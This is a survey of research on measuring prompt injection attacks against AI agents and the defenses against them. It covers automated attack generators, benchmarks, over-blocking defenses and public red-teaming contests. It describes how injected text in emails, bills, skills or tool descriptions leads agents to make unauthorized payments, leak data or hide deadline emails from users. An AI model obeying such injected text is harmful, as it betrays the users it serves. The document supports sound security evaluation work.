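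They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5, so much of its extra coverage came from techniques that rarely worked. AutoPI's lead was larger on the cases the template had failed to break, where it showed 26.0 techniques to PIMiner's 20.8 in samples of 132.

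The remaining check uses no taxonomy. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and places texts it considers similar close together. With each vector $x_i$ scaled to length one, the diversity of $k$ injections is their average distance from one another:

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-x_i\cdot x_j\bigr)$$

Identical texts score 0. Before measuring, the researchers masked the attacker's goal so that different goals would not count as different attacks. AutoPI scored slightly higher than PIMiner with an embedding model instructed to focus on rhetorical strategy, but PIMiner scored higher with another model that had no such instruction. On the cases that the template had not broken, AutoPI scored higher with both models. The checks support the claim that AutoPI finds more varied attacks on those harder cases, but over all cases its advantage is small and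 depends on the measure.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, come from very few successes, because each attacker broke only four to six of the 97 cases. AutoPI covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Yin and colleagues' attacker, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. The paper's abstract describes this as 25% to 400% higher coverage. Four of AutoPI's six successes came from AgentDojo's template and covered three classes, and the other two successes added one class each. One more success for any attacker could change the ranking.

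### Counting consequences and places

AutoPI varies the wording of an injection, while AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goal and where the injected text appears. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Google that varies the wording, the goal and the location. It counts each distinct combination of consequence (such as an unauthorized payment), injection method and environment (such as the user's calendar) as one vulnerability if at least one test of that combination succeeds.

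ASPIRE first uses the descriptions of the agent's tools to draw a graph of the paths by which outside text could reach an action, for instance from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an outgoing email. Two language models then propose tests. The *Explore* model looks for consequences that no test has yet produced. The *Exploit* model revises attacks that nearly worked and checks whether a known weakness extends to other methods or environments. Another component writes the injection and an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to it. After each test, ASPIRE records how far the injection got along its path.

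He et al. also ran each of the two models alone against agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of executed tests that succeeded.

| Search | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit alone had a higher ASR than Explore alone but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, so the two measures rank these searches in opposite orders. Part of the gap in vulnerabilities found comes from the design, because the Exploit-only version could work only on candidates identified before testing began.

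ASR and the number of vulnerabilities also rank defenses differently. On AgentDojo's environments, PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's ASR the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities and PIGuard removed 12. These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. All six injection methods that had worked without a defense still worked against both.

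ASPIRE's attack success rate is not comparable with AgentDojo's, because ASPIRE writes both the user's request and the attack, and can choose a request that suits the attack. ASPIRE also counts vulnerabilities, while AutoPI counts techniques. ASPIRE's 96 combinations use only six injection methods and differ mostly in what the agent did and where it read the injected text.

A plain count can also hide an uneven spread. If 97 of 100 successes lead to payments and three other consequences occur once each, a count says the search covered all four. He and colleagues therefore report normalized entropy as well:

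$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of vulnerabilities in category $k$. An even spread scores 1, and the lopsided example scores about 0.12. The entropy across consequences was 0.90 when Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the search and 0.59 when the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did, because the smaller model's successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm.

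### Training on too few kinds of attack

Developers often train a model on the attacks a test finds, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks, so a narrow search can leave gaps in the defense too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a pilot experiment with this problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of an attack family that the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, an increase of about 21 cases out of 420.

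That rise, which other papers tend to quote, is not typical of the experiment. Across all five unseen families of fixed attacks, the average ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The average alone would have hidden that the training made the model weaker against one kind of attack. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

A later experiment by a team from the same universities compared training attacks produced by PISmith and RL-Hammer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set failed in 19 of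 40 cases, and the other copy failed in 11.

The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition, since both programs tend to reuse a trick once it works. The pattern appeared in three of their four setups. But the two sets came from different programs and may differ in more than variety, and simple attacks had already broken all 40 cases. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a better defense, but weaker evidence that variety explains the difference.

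### Who decides what counts as a different attack

Any coverage score depends on how the attacks are categorized. The same successful AutoPI injections against Qwen3.6-35B cover 100% of PIAtlas's classes, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques. Splitting one technique into five would change the technique score even if the attacker and target stayed the same.

Damianakis and Psounis reply that their classes follow from how models process text. They also sorted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, though they did the sorting themselves. They report that a language model's labels closely matched those of the first author, who worked without seeing the model's answers. This agreement shows that the definitions are clear enough to apply consistently, but another researcher might still draw the boundaries elsewhere.

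The objection is strongest against a single percentage, such as a claim that a test covers 91% of techniques. It matters less when two attackers are compared on the same target with the same published list of techniques, although a different list might still change which one ranks higher. AutoPI has not yet been run with another list. PIAtlas also deliberately leaves out where the attacker's text appears and what the attacker wants, so a test could include all 34 techniques and still plant every one in an email.

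Another weakness of labels is that they record what a text contains, not what made it work. On the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, PIMiner's successful injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's averaged 1.6, so samples of eight successes covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. An injection that combines five techniques may have needed only one of them, which a tester could check by removing them one at a time.

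Embedding distance doesn't require a list of techniques, but superficial edits can inflate it. According to *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), attackers rewarded for diversity tend to satisfy the measure without becoming more diverse. Zorz reports that RL-Hammer did this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Technique labels are harder to inflate. PIAtlas lists altered characters and distracting noise as forms of obfuscation, so such edits might earn a label, but repeating them would not raise the count. Embeddings can also place two texts close together even though they mislead the agent in different ways. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, which relies on embedding distances, acknowledges that diversity is hard to measure and includes sample attacks so readers can judge for themselves.

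A third option is to learn the categories from the attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring strategies. The attacker earns a larger reward when its new injection fits the dictionary poorly. Successful injections of this kind then help form the next dictionary, so the set of categories can grow during the search, unlike Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid. But a changing dictionary is a poor basis for comparing attackers, so the researchers had to use a separate fixed one to track progress.

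The reward was tested over five phases, with a new defender trained on the attacks from each phase. From the first phase to the last, the attack success rate of an unseen attack family fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with the reward and rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without it. However, the run with the reward started from a much weaker defender, and the two runs finished only five percentage points apart.

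## Open-ended tasks and environments

Attack generators and lists of techniques change only the attacker's side of a test, but the user's requests and the environment determine how much a defense can block without losing utility. If an agent can plan every task in a suite before it reads any outside content, a defense can freeze the plan and refuse all other actions. An injection that needs an extra action will then fail, however well the attacker writes it. If the emails and web pages in the suite never contain a useful instruction, a defense can delete every instruction it finds there. Both defenses would achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) and high utility on these suites but fail users whose tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way, a problem that better attacks would not reveal.

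### Three criticisms of AgentDojo

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the main prompt injection benchmarks allow both shortcuts. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. For example, a request to pay the bill in a named file always leads to the same two tool calls, one to read the file and one to send the money. They also argue that outside content in these benchmarks rarely contains helpful instructions, although real web pages often do, such as an instruction to log in at checkout. They consider the tasks too simple as well.

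AgentDyn has 60 handwritten user tasks, 20 each in online shopping, daily life and managing code on GitHub. Every task requires replanning, and the agent cannot finish without coming across at least one helpful instruction. Pairing the tasks with 28 injection tasks produces 560 security cases.

| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Steps | 3.49 | 7.10 |
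| Applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |

AgentDyn's environment is more realistic than AgentDojo's. Its web pages are in HTML, new emails can arrive while the agent works, and injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly write. For example, one of AgentDojo's injections is in the main text of a personal website whose owner is harmless, whereas AgentDyn puts such text in an advertising banner.

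Li and colleagues call the tasks open-ended because the agent cannot foresee every step, but the benchmark has a fixed list of tasks and, by default, uses a single attack template from AgentDojo.

### A purchase that needs a code

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a lamp from an online shop. The obvious plan is to search for the lamp, add it to the basket and check out. In AgentDyn's shop, the checkout tool can respond that the buyer must first verify the account with a one-time password, which the shop has emailed. The agent then has to find the code in the inbox and submit it, although the user mentioned none of this.

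A plan-bound defense fails because it decides too early what the agent can do. Tool Filter, for example, asks a model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the rest. Email tools look irrelevant to buying a lamp, so it removes them, and the agent cannot read the one-time password sent by email. CaMeL writes its program from the user's request alone, so the program has no step for an unexpected password. A designer could add a branch for one-time passwords, but the next shop might require something else.

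A filter fails for a different reason. It targets instructions in tool results, and the shop's message is one. If the filter deletes the message, the agent sees only that the checkout did not go through.

Obeying every such message would be unsafe, because an attacker could post a nearly identical one in a product review, asking for the code to be sent elsewhere. A defense therefore has to account for the source of the text and the consequences of obeying it.

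### Ten defenses on AgentDyn

The results in the table are for GPT-4o, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two defenses work by prompting, the next three are filters, and the last four restrict the agent's actions.

| Defense | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
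| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Every defense that brought the attack success rate below 5% also lowered the agent's utility by at least 23 points. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning permissions across so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT kept more utility because it can approve some departures from its plan.

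PromptGuard 2 did well without attacks, but under attack utility fell from 60.0% to 20.8% because it discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection, including the information the user needs. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could therefore plant an injection that the filter is sure to catch.

Li and colleagues consider MetaSecAlign the most practical of these defenses, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Its base model completed only 10% of the tasks, so MetaSecAlign's higher utility probably reflects better tool use more than security. Its 9.0% ASR was measured with a fixed attack template, and the search by Nasr and colleagues broke the same defense in 96% of AgentDojo cases.

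AgentDyn's attacks are weak. Its fixed template succeeded in at most 5.0% of cases against undefended GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an attack that Li and colleagues adapted by hand reached only 5.6%. They acknowledge this and say that the suite mainly tests utility. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini with the Protect AI filter completed only 1.7% of users' tasks but carried out the attacker's goal in 19.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% under the fixed template.

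The utility figures also depend on an instruction to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. Li and colleagues added it because agents often stopped to ask before unexpected steps, such as requesting a password. The instruction allows scoring without a person present, but it rules out a reasonable way to handle the lamp purchase, which is to explain that the shop requires a code from the inbox and ask permission to read it. The results therefore show how these defenses perform when no user is available to answer.

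### Measuring over-defense

The simplest measure of over-defense is how much utility drops when a tester installs a defense but runs no attack. PIGuard lowers GPT-4o's utility by 43.3 points. With only 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, so small differences may be chance. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, appears to raise utility by ten points, but that is only six tasks.

The drop also depends on how the tester installs the defense. Ma and colleagues deleted only the sentences a filter flagged, instead of the whole tool result. GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard completed 25.0% of AgentDyn's tasks in their tests and 16.7% in Li and colleagues' tests. This five-task difference is weak evidence, but keeping the rest of the tool result should help.

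Task-level utility does not show which action a defense wrongly blocked. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, measure this directly. They paired 479 successful attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with clean runs of the same tasks. They then identified 3,112 points at which the agent was about to send a message, change stored data or submit a result. At each point, a defense sees the history so far and must pass or block the action. The authors had already labelled each action according to whether it resulted from the injection and advanced the attacker's goal. This gives two rates:

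$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful actions blocked}}{\text{all harmful actions}},\qquad \text{false-block rate}=\frac{\text{other actions blocked}}{\text{all other actions}}$$

In one of their cases, an agent handling refunds reads a false note that an earlier refund never arrived. It checks the order and the amount against genuine records, accepts the claim and pays $3,612.59 again. The agent had also relied on outside data to issue its two legitimate refunds, so a defense that blocked every action influenced by outside data would have stopped all three payments. Such influence therefore cannot by itself justify blocking an action.

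Liu and colleagues' own defense checks whether an untrusted source had an unjustified effect on any part of an action. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the judgments, it blocked 86.1% of harmful actions and 6.0% of harmless ones in the Claude Code runs. ARGUS, the best earlier defense they tested with the same model, blocked 44.1% of harmful actions and 32.5% of harmless ones.

A 6% false-block rate can still ruin long tasks. If mistakes are independent and each has probability $f$, the chance of at least one in $m$ legitimate actions is

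$$1-(1-f)^m$$

At $f=0.06$, this is 17% for three actions, about the number in each run of this benchmark, and 84% for thirty. A defense that looks acceptable on short tasks may therefore interrupt most long ones.

### Requests that leave decisions open

The wording of the user's request also affects how easily an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much they leave to outside content:

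- *Fully specified*: the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one stated in the request.
- *Parameter-open*: the user names the action but leaves a detail to outside content, as in paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file.
- *Action-open*: the user leaves the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

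| Agent, defense and attack | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defense, fixed template | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defense, fixed template | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, AutoDojo | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Protect AI, AutoDojo | 3.9% | 6.3% | 20.8% |

The 31.1% follows from PIGuard's overall ASR of 28.0%, and Ma and colleagues report the other figures directly.

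Leaving details for the agent to fill in helps the attacker because the injection no longer has to sound like a command. When the user has specified every detail, the attacker must persuade the agent to do something extra. But if the agent has been told to take the payee from a document, the attacker only has to put a false payee there, as in the bill that got past PIGuard.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the ASR at or below 11% for all three types. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, so the agent cannot take the attacker's action however the injection is worded. The same restriction can prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks on the to-do list.

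The action-open results come from only 24 cases across four user tasks, three in Slack and one in banking. Most fully specified cases come from the travel suite, where AutoDojo had the most difficulty, so differences between suites may explain part of the gap. AgentDyn is a larger check, with 114 action-open cases. There, the ASR for action-open requests reached 77.8% in both the shopping and GitHub suites, but never exceeded 25.4% in either for fully specified requests. The daily-life suite showed no such pattern. With no defense, GPT-4o-mini had an ASR above 66% for every type of request, apparently because it made similar tool calls whatever the user had asked.

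Only 6% of the AgentDojo cases in this analysis are action-open. If action-open tasks make up a larger share of what people delegate in practice, the suite's overall ASR will understate their risk, even with a good attack generator.

### Simulated copies of real services

Writing environments by hand is slow, and several groups have looked for ways to produce more of them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 domains. Agents use them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each simulated tool has the same name, description, inputs and output format as the official version, or as a widely used community version if no official one exists. This lets testers plug in existing agents. Testers can also reset a service to any saved state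 between runs.

DTap has 6,682 tasks: 2,806 ordinary tasks that measure utility, 1,998 that contain indirect attacks, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. Every attack has its own judge, which checks the final state of the environment, for example whether PayPal processed an unauthorized payment.

The table shows eight combinations of a model and a framework, the software that runs the model as an agent.

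| Framework | Model | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
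| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered the indirect ASR by 11 points and the direct ASR by 20, and reduced utility by only two points. Testing the model alone would not have shown this difference.

DTap also covers attacks that AgentDojo leaves out, in which the attacker alters a tool's description or a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. Attacks through skills succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 83.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% for attacks through environment content such as emails.

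An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to break a stand-in agent, which in the paper's example was built on GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's framework. Human experts then selected successful attacks, and every other agent faced this same set. The ASR therefore measures how well attacks on one agent transfer to another, which may favour agents that differ from the stand-in. This cannot fully explain the differences in ASR, since the Gemini agent had the highest indirect ASR, but an attacker who practised on Claude Code might well achieve an ASR above 25.2%.

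### Converting ordinary benchmarks

Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months on DTap, or roughly 2.4 hours per task, and the project used about $120,000 in API credits. Ordinary agent benchmarks change faster than such a project can follow. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, went from version 2.0 to 4.0 within 2026. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, therefore convert existing benchmarks into injection tests and reuse their tasks, tools and success checks. The conversion works as follows:

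1. An agent attempts an ordinary task with no attack, and the program records everything it reads and does.
2. A language model works out which pieces of text the agent needed for its actions and who owns each piece.
3. The model chooses a piece of text that an attacker could control, sets a harmful goal and writes a scoring rule.
4. An attacking model writes an injection and revises it for up to 12 rounds.
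5. The program places the final injection in the original environment and runs the agent again.

Step 3 depends on the attacker's role. A *bystander* owns text that the agent reads but doesn't need, such as an unrelated email, so any harmful goal counts as an attack. A *participant* owns text that the task relies on, and they have a right to influence the result. For example, a job applicant who describes their qualifications in a résumé, even falsely, is not committing prompt injection, but one who tells the agent to hire them is, because applicants don't make hiring decisions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues call this the owner-authority rule.

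The rule makes it unclear how to count some of AutoDojo's successes, such as that altered bill. If the attacker is the biller, the bill is closer to a dishonest invoice than to a prompt injection, and a careful human assistant might pay it too. If someone else tampered with the bill, it is an attack, but the agent may be unable to tell. Part of the high ASR on delegated requests may therefore measure trust in false data, which a defense against injected commands cannot fix.

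The program discards an attack if the attacker could not actually edit the chosen text, if the goal is not harmful or falls within the owner's authority, or if the scoring rule is unclear or already satisfied in the clean run. Wang, Xiang and colleagues started with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and obtained 183 attacks on 107 tasks. The table gives results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on AppWorld, which simulates a personal assistant with many apps, and VitaBench, which simulates customer service.

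| Defense | AppWorld ASR | AppWorld utility | VitaBench ASR | VitaBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 88.8% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 92.6% |
| Data Sentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% | 43.5% | 92.5% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | Incompatible | Incompatible |

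No defense did well on both measures. The two prompting defenses look surprisingly good, since the search by Nasr and colleagues broke both almost completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that search had up to 800 tries per case and this attacker had 12. CaMeL's low ASR is also hard to interpret, because the program could not always deliver its injections to CaMeL. An attack counts as successful here if the agent requests the harmful tool call with the right details, even if the call then fails. This is a looser standard than DTap's.

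### Environments that change under attack

Even a converted benchmark inherits the length and variety of the original tasks. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the tasks as well. A language model starts from a short description of a work situation, such as a project lead preparing a weekly report from support, email and calendar records. It selects suitable tools and skills from a collection of almost 590,000, plans a workflow in which every step has the inputs it needs, and writes the files. It also writes an evaluator, a hidden program that detects unsafe results.

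A scenario enters the collection only if it loads and runs and the evaluator correctly distinguishes a staged safe result from a staged unsafe one. If a check fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the scenario. This process produced 10,513 scenarios in 50 domains. The median scenario takes 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap and 2 in AgentDojo, counted the same way.

During a test, the user's task and the evaluator stay the same while the attacker changes the environment. The attacker can edit files, tool descriptions, saved memories and other material that the agent reads. After each run, the attacker receives the evaluator's score and plans further changes, some of which work only when combined with earlier ones. In one pattern, the agent checks a file and finds it safe, and the risky content later reappears in a place the agent trusts.

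Across 15 agent frameworks and five models, attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time, counting an attack as successful only if both the evaluator and a second language model confirmed it. The success rate ranged from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker that could change only the agent's standing instructions. On GPT-5.5, the full attacker's success rate was about two percentage points higher than this attacker's in the simplest scenarios and over 17 points higher in the most complex. Tests on short tasks can therefore miss much of the advantage an attacker gains by controlling the environment.

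The harm also took time to appear, with a median of 37 actions between an agent first reading altered content and producing its first unsafe output. A test that stopped after ten or twenty steps would have recorded many of these runs as safe.

OpenART comes closest of these suites to being open-ended, because it can keep generating scenarios and its changes to them are not limited to a preset list. But its scenarios vary less than the number of domains suggests. The published instructions for the scenario generator require every unsafe result to be a leak of confidential material into something public, such as an upload or a message, which rules out harms like a payment to the wrong account. The 85.0% figure is therefore mainly evidence about leaks, and it applies to an attacker who can revise the environment repeatedly with the evaluator's help.

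### Solvability, plausibility and cost

A generated scenario can run without errors and still be a poor test. People who audited a sample of OpenART's evaluators found 99.3% of them correct, which supports the scoring but doesn't show that anyone would ask for the tasks being scored. One retail scenario has a compliance specialist check permissions, queue routing and archiving across reporting and mapping tools, which is hard to match to a real job. Tasks taken from an established benchmark avoid some of this risk because people have already tried to solve them. But MetaPI relies on a language model to judge which text mattered and what the text's owner may decide, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are hard to verify.

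An attacker's changes can also make a solvable task unsolvable. Agents completed 87.4% of OpenART's tasks on average, but Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this in the original environments, so it does not show that a careful agent could still finish safely after the attacker had rewritten the files. If there is no safe way to finish, the agent can only stop or fail, and a high ASR is weaker evidence about its judgment. Testers could check this by having a person or a trusted program complete a sample of the altered scenarios.

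Results from simulated tools may not carry over to real services. DTap argues that its results will, because it reproduces what an agent sees of PayPal or Gmail. But a real attack may also have to get past spam filters, fraud checks and limits on new accounts, and a simulation without them can overstate what an attacker would achieve. A simulation with too little ordinary clutter may also make the injected text unusually easy for the agent to notice.

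Longer tasks also make adaptive attacks expensive. Twelve rounds of revision take about 24 tool calls on a median AgentDojo task and almost 1,200 on a median OpenART scenario. Some defenses increase the cost further. On AppWorld, DRIFT used 1.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and CaMeL used 2.3 times as many. Because of cost, Ma and colleagues tested only two models on AgentDyn, and MetaPI's attacker stops after 12 rounds.

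Longer tasks cost more to run, but each run may provide less information about an agent's security. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o's utility under attack fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks of more than ten steps. The attack success rate (ASR) was highest at around six steps and then declined. An agent that fails early may never reach the injected text, so a low ASR on long tasks can reflect weak ability rather than good security.

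## Public competitions as a source of new attacks

Organizers can also renew a test by inviting people to attack it, which brings in ideas that an automated attacker may never try. A competition is a dynamic suite while it runs, because contestants revise their attacks as they see how the system responds. Afterwards, the attacks that worked on the models of that time become a fixed benchmark when replayed on later models, so the test stays current only if the organizers keep running new rounds.

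### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public platform that tests models on ordinary language tasks in repeated rounds. At the time, models often overtook people on a benchmark within a few years but still failed on simple examples from outside it. On Dynabench, an annotator writes an example and immediately sees whether the current model gets it wrong. Other people then check that the annotator's answer is correct. The organizers train a new model on the examples collected so far, and annotators try to fool it in the next round.

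The hate speech task went through four such rounds. In another task, natural language inference, a model must decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The first three rounds of that task came from an earlier project, Adversarial NLI. Models that scored above 90% on the standard datasets did not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds.

Kiela and colleagues proposed measuring progress by how often people fool the model. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowd workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. That may mean the model had improved, or that the workers had run out of ideas. Kiela and colleagues predicted that expert linguists would become essential.

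Examples written to fool one model may fit that model's weaknesses too closely. For the fourth inference round, Kiela and colleagues therefore used two models with different designs as targets. They also found that annotators wrote more varied sentiment examples when they started by editing a sentence from a real review. But a platform for new rounds doesn't guarantee that anyone will run them. *Dynatask* (2022) mentions a group that used Dynabench for its leaderboard and had not yet collected data there.

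### Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject

*Tensor Trust* (2023) presents an online game based on prompt injection. Players write instructions telling a language model to grant access only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to gain access without seeing the code or the instructions. They can send the model any message they like. Success is easy to check because the model either grants access or doesn't. The game ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many of the attacks also worked on other models.

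*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest closer to a real indirect injection. Contestants wrote an email to a user whose AI assistant would later read it while summarizing or searching the inbox. The email had to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. Contestants knew how the assistant found emails, which defense was running and how it worked. They did not know the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool, and they never saw the assistant's reply. After each attempt, they learned only which steps had succeeded, such as getting past the defense.

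The contest drew 839 participants and 461,640 submissions over two phases. For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new wording. Of the 208,095 different texts submitted, about 29,000 made the assistant call the email tool, but only about 3,000 of those also got past the defenses. Attacks that the defenses caught were much more likely to trigger the tool than attacks they missed, so contestants faced the same trade-off as AutoDojo did against PIGuard.

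The contest used two fairly weak models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on other models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 47% on GPT-5 Mini and 32% on MetaSecAlign. The replayed attacks weren't written for GPT-5 Mini, but they succeeded far more often than AgentDojo's fixed template, which never worked on that model in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

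### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a red-teaming contest, in which participants attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest in March and April 2025, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

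The organizers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. In each, contestants tried to make an agent break its own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant text in data it would read. Indirect injections had an attack success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These rates are per user session, so they aren't comparable with the one-in-29 figure. Contestants broke every model on every behavior they targeted.

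Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behavior, models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With ten, most failed on nearly all of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so contestants could not have tailored their attacks to them.

Attacks that beat the more robust models generally worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) puts the transfer rate between 15% and 50%, depending on the model. Some attacks needed almost no adjustment; one message, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

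### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, also run by Gray Swan, added the requirement that attacks stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues argue that most people look only at an agent's final answer, so an agent that hides what it did can cause more harm than one that mentions something odd.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The injection has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

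The contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each attack normally had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as not mentioning the injection, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios used only the first check, so success there didn't depend on whether the agent hid the attack.

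Each participant saw the models under random names, which made it hard to favour or avoid a model because of its reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 3.2%. ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

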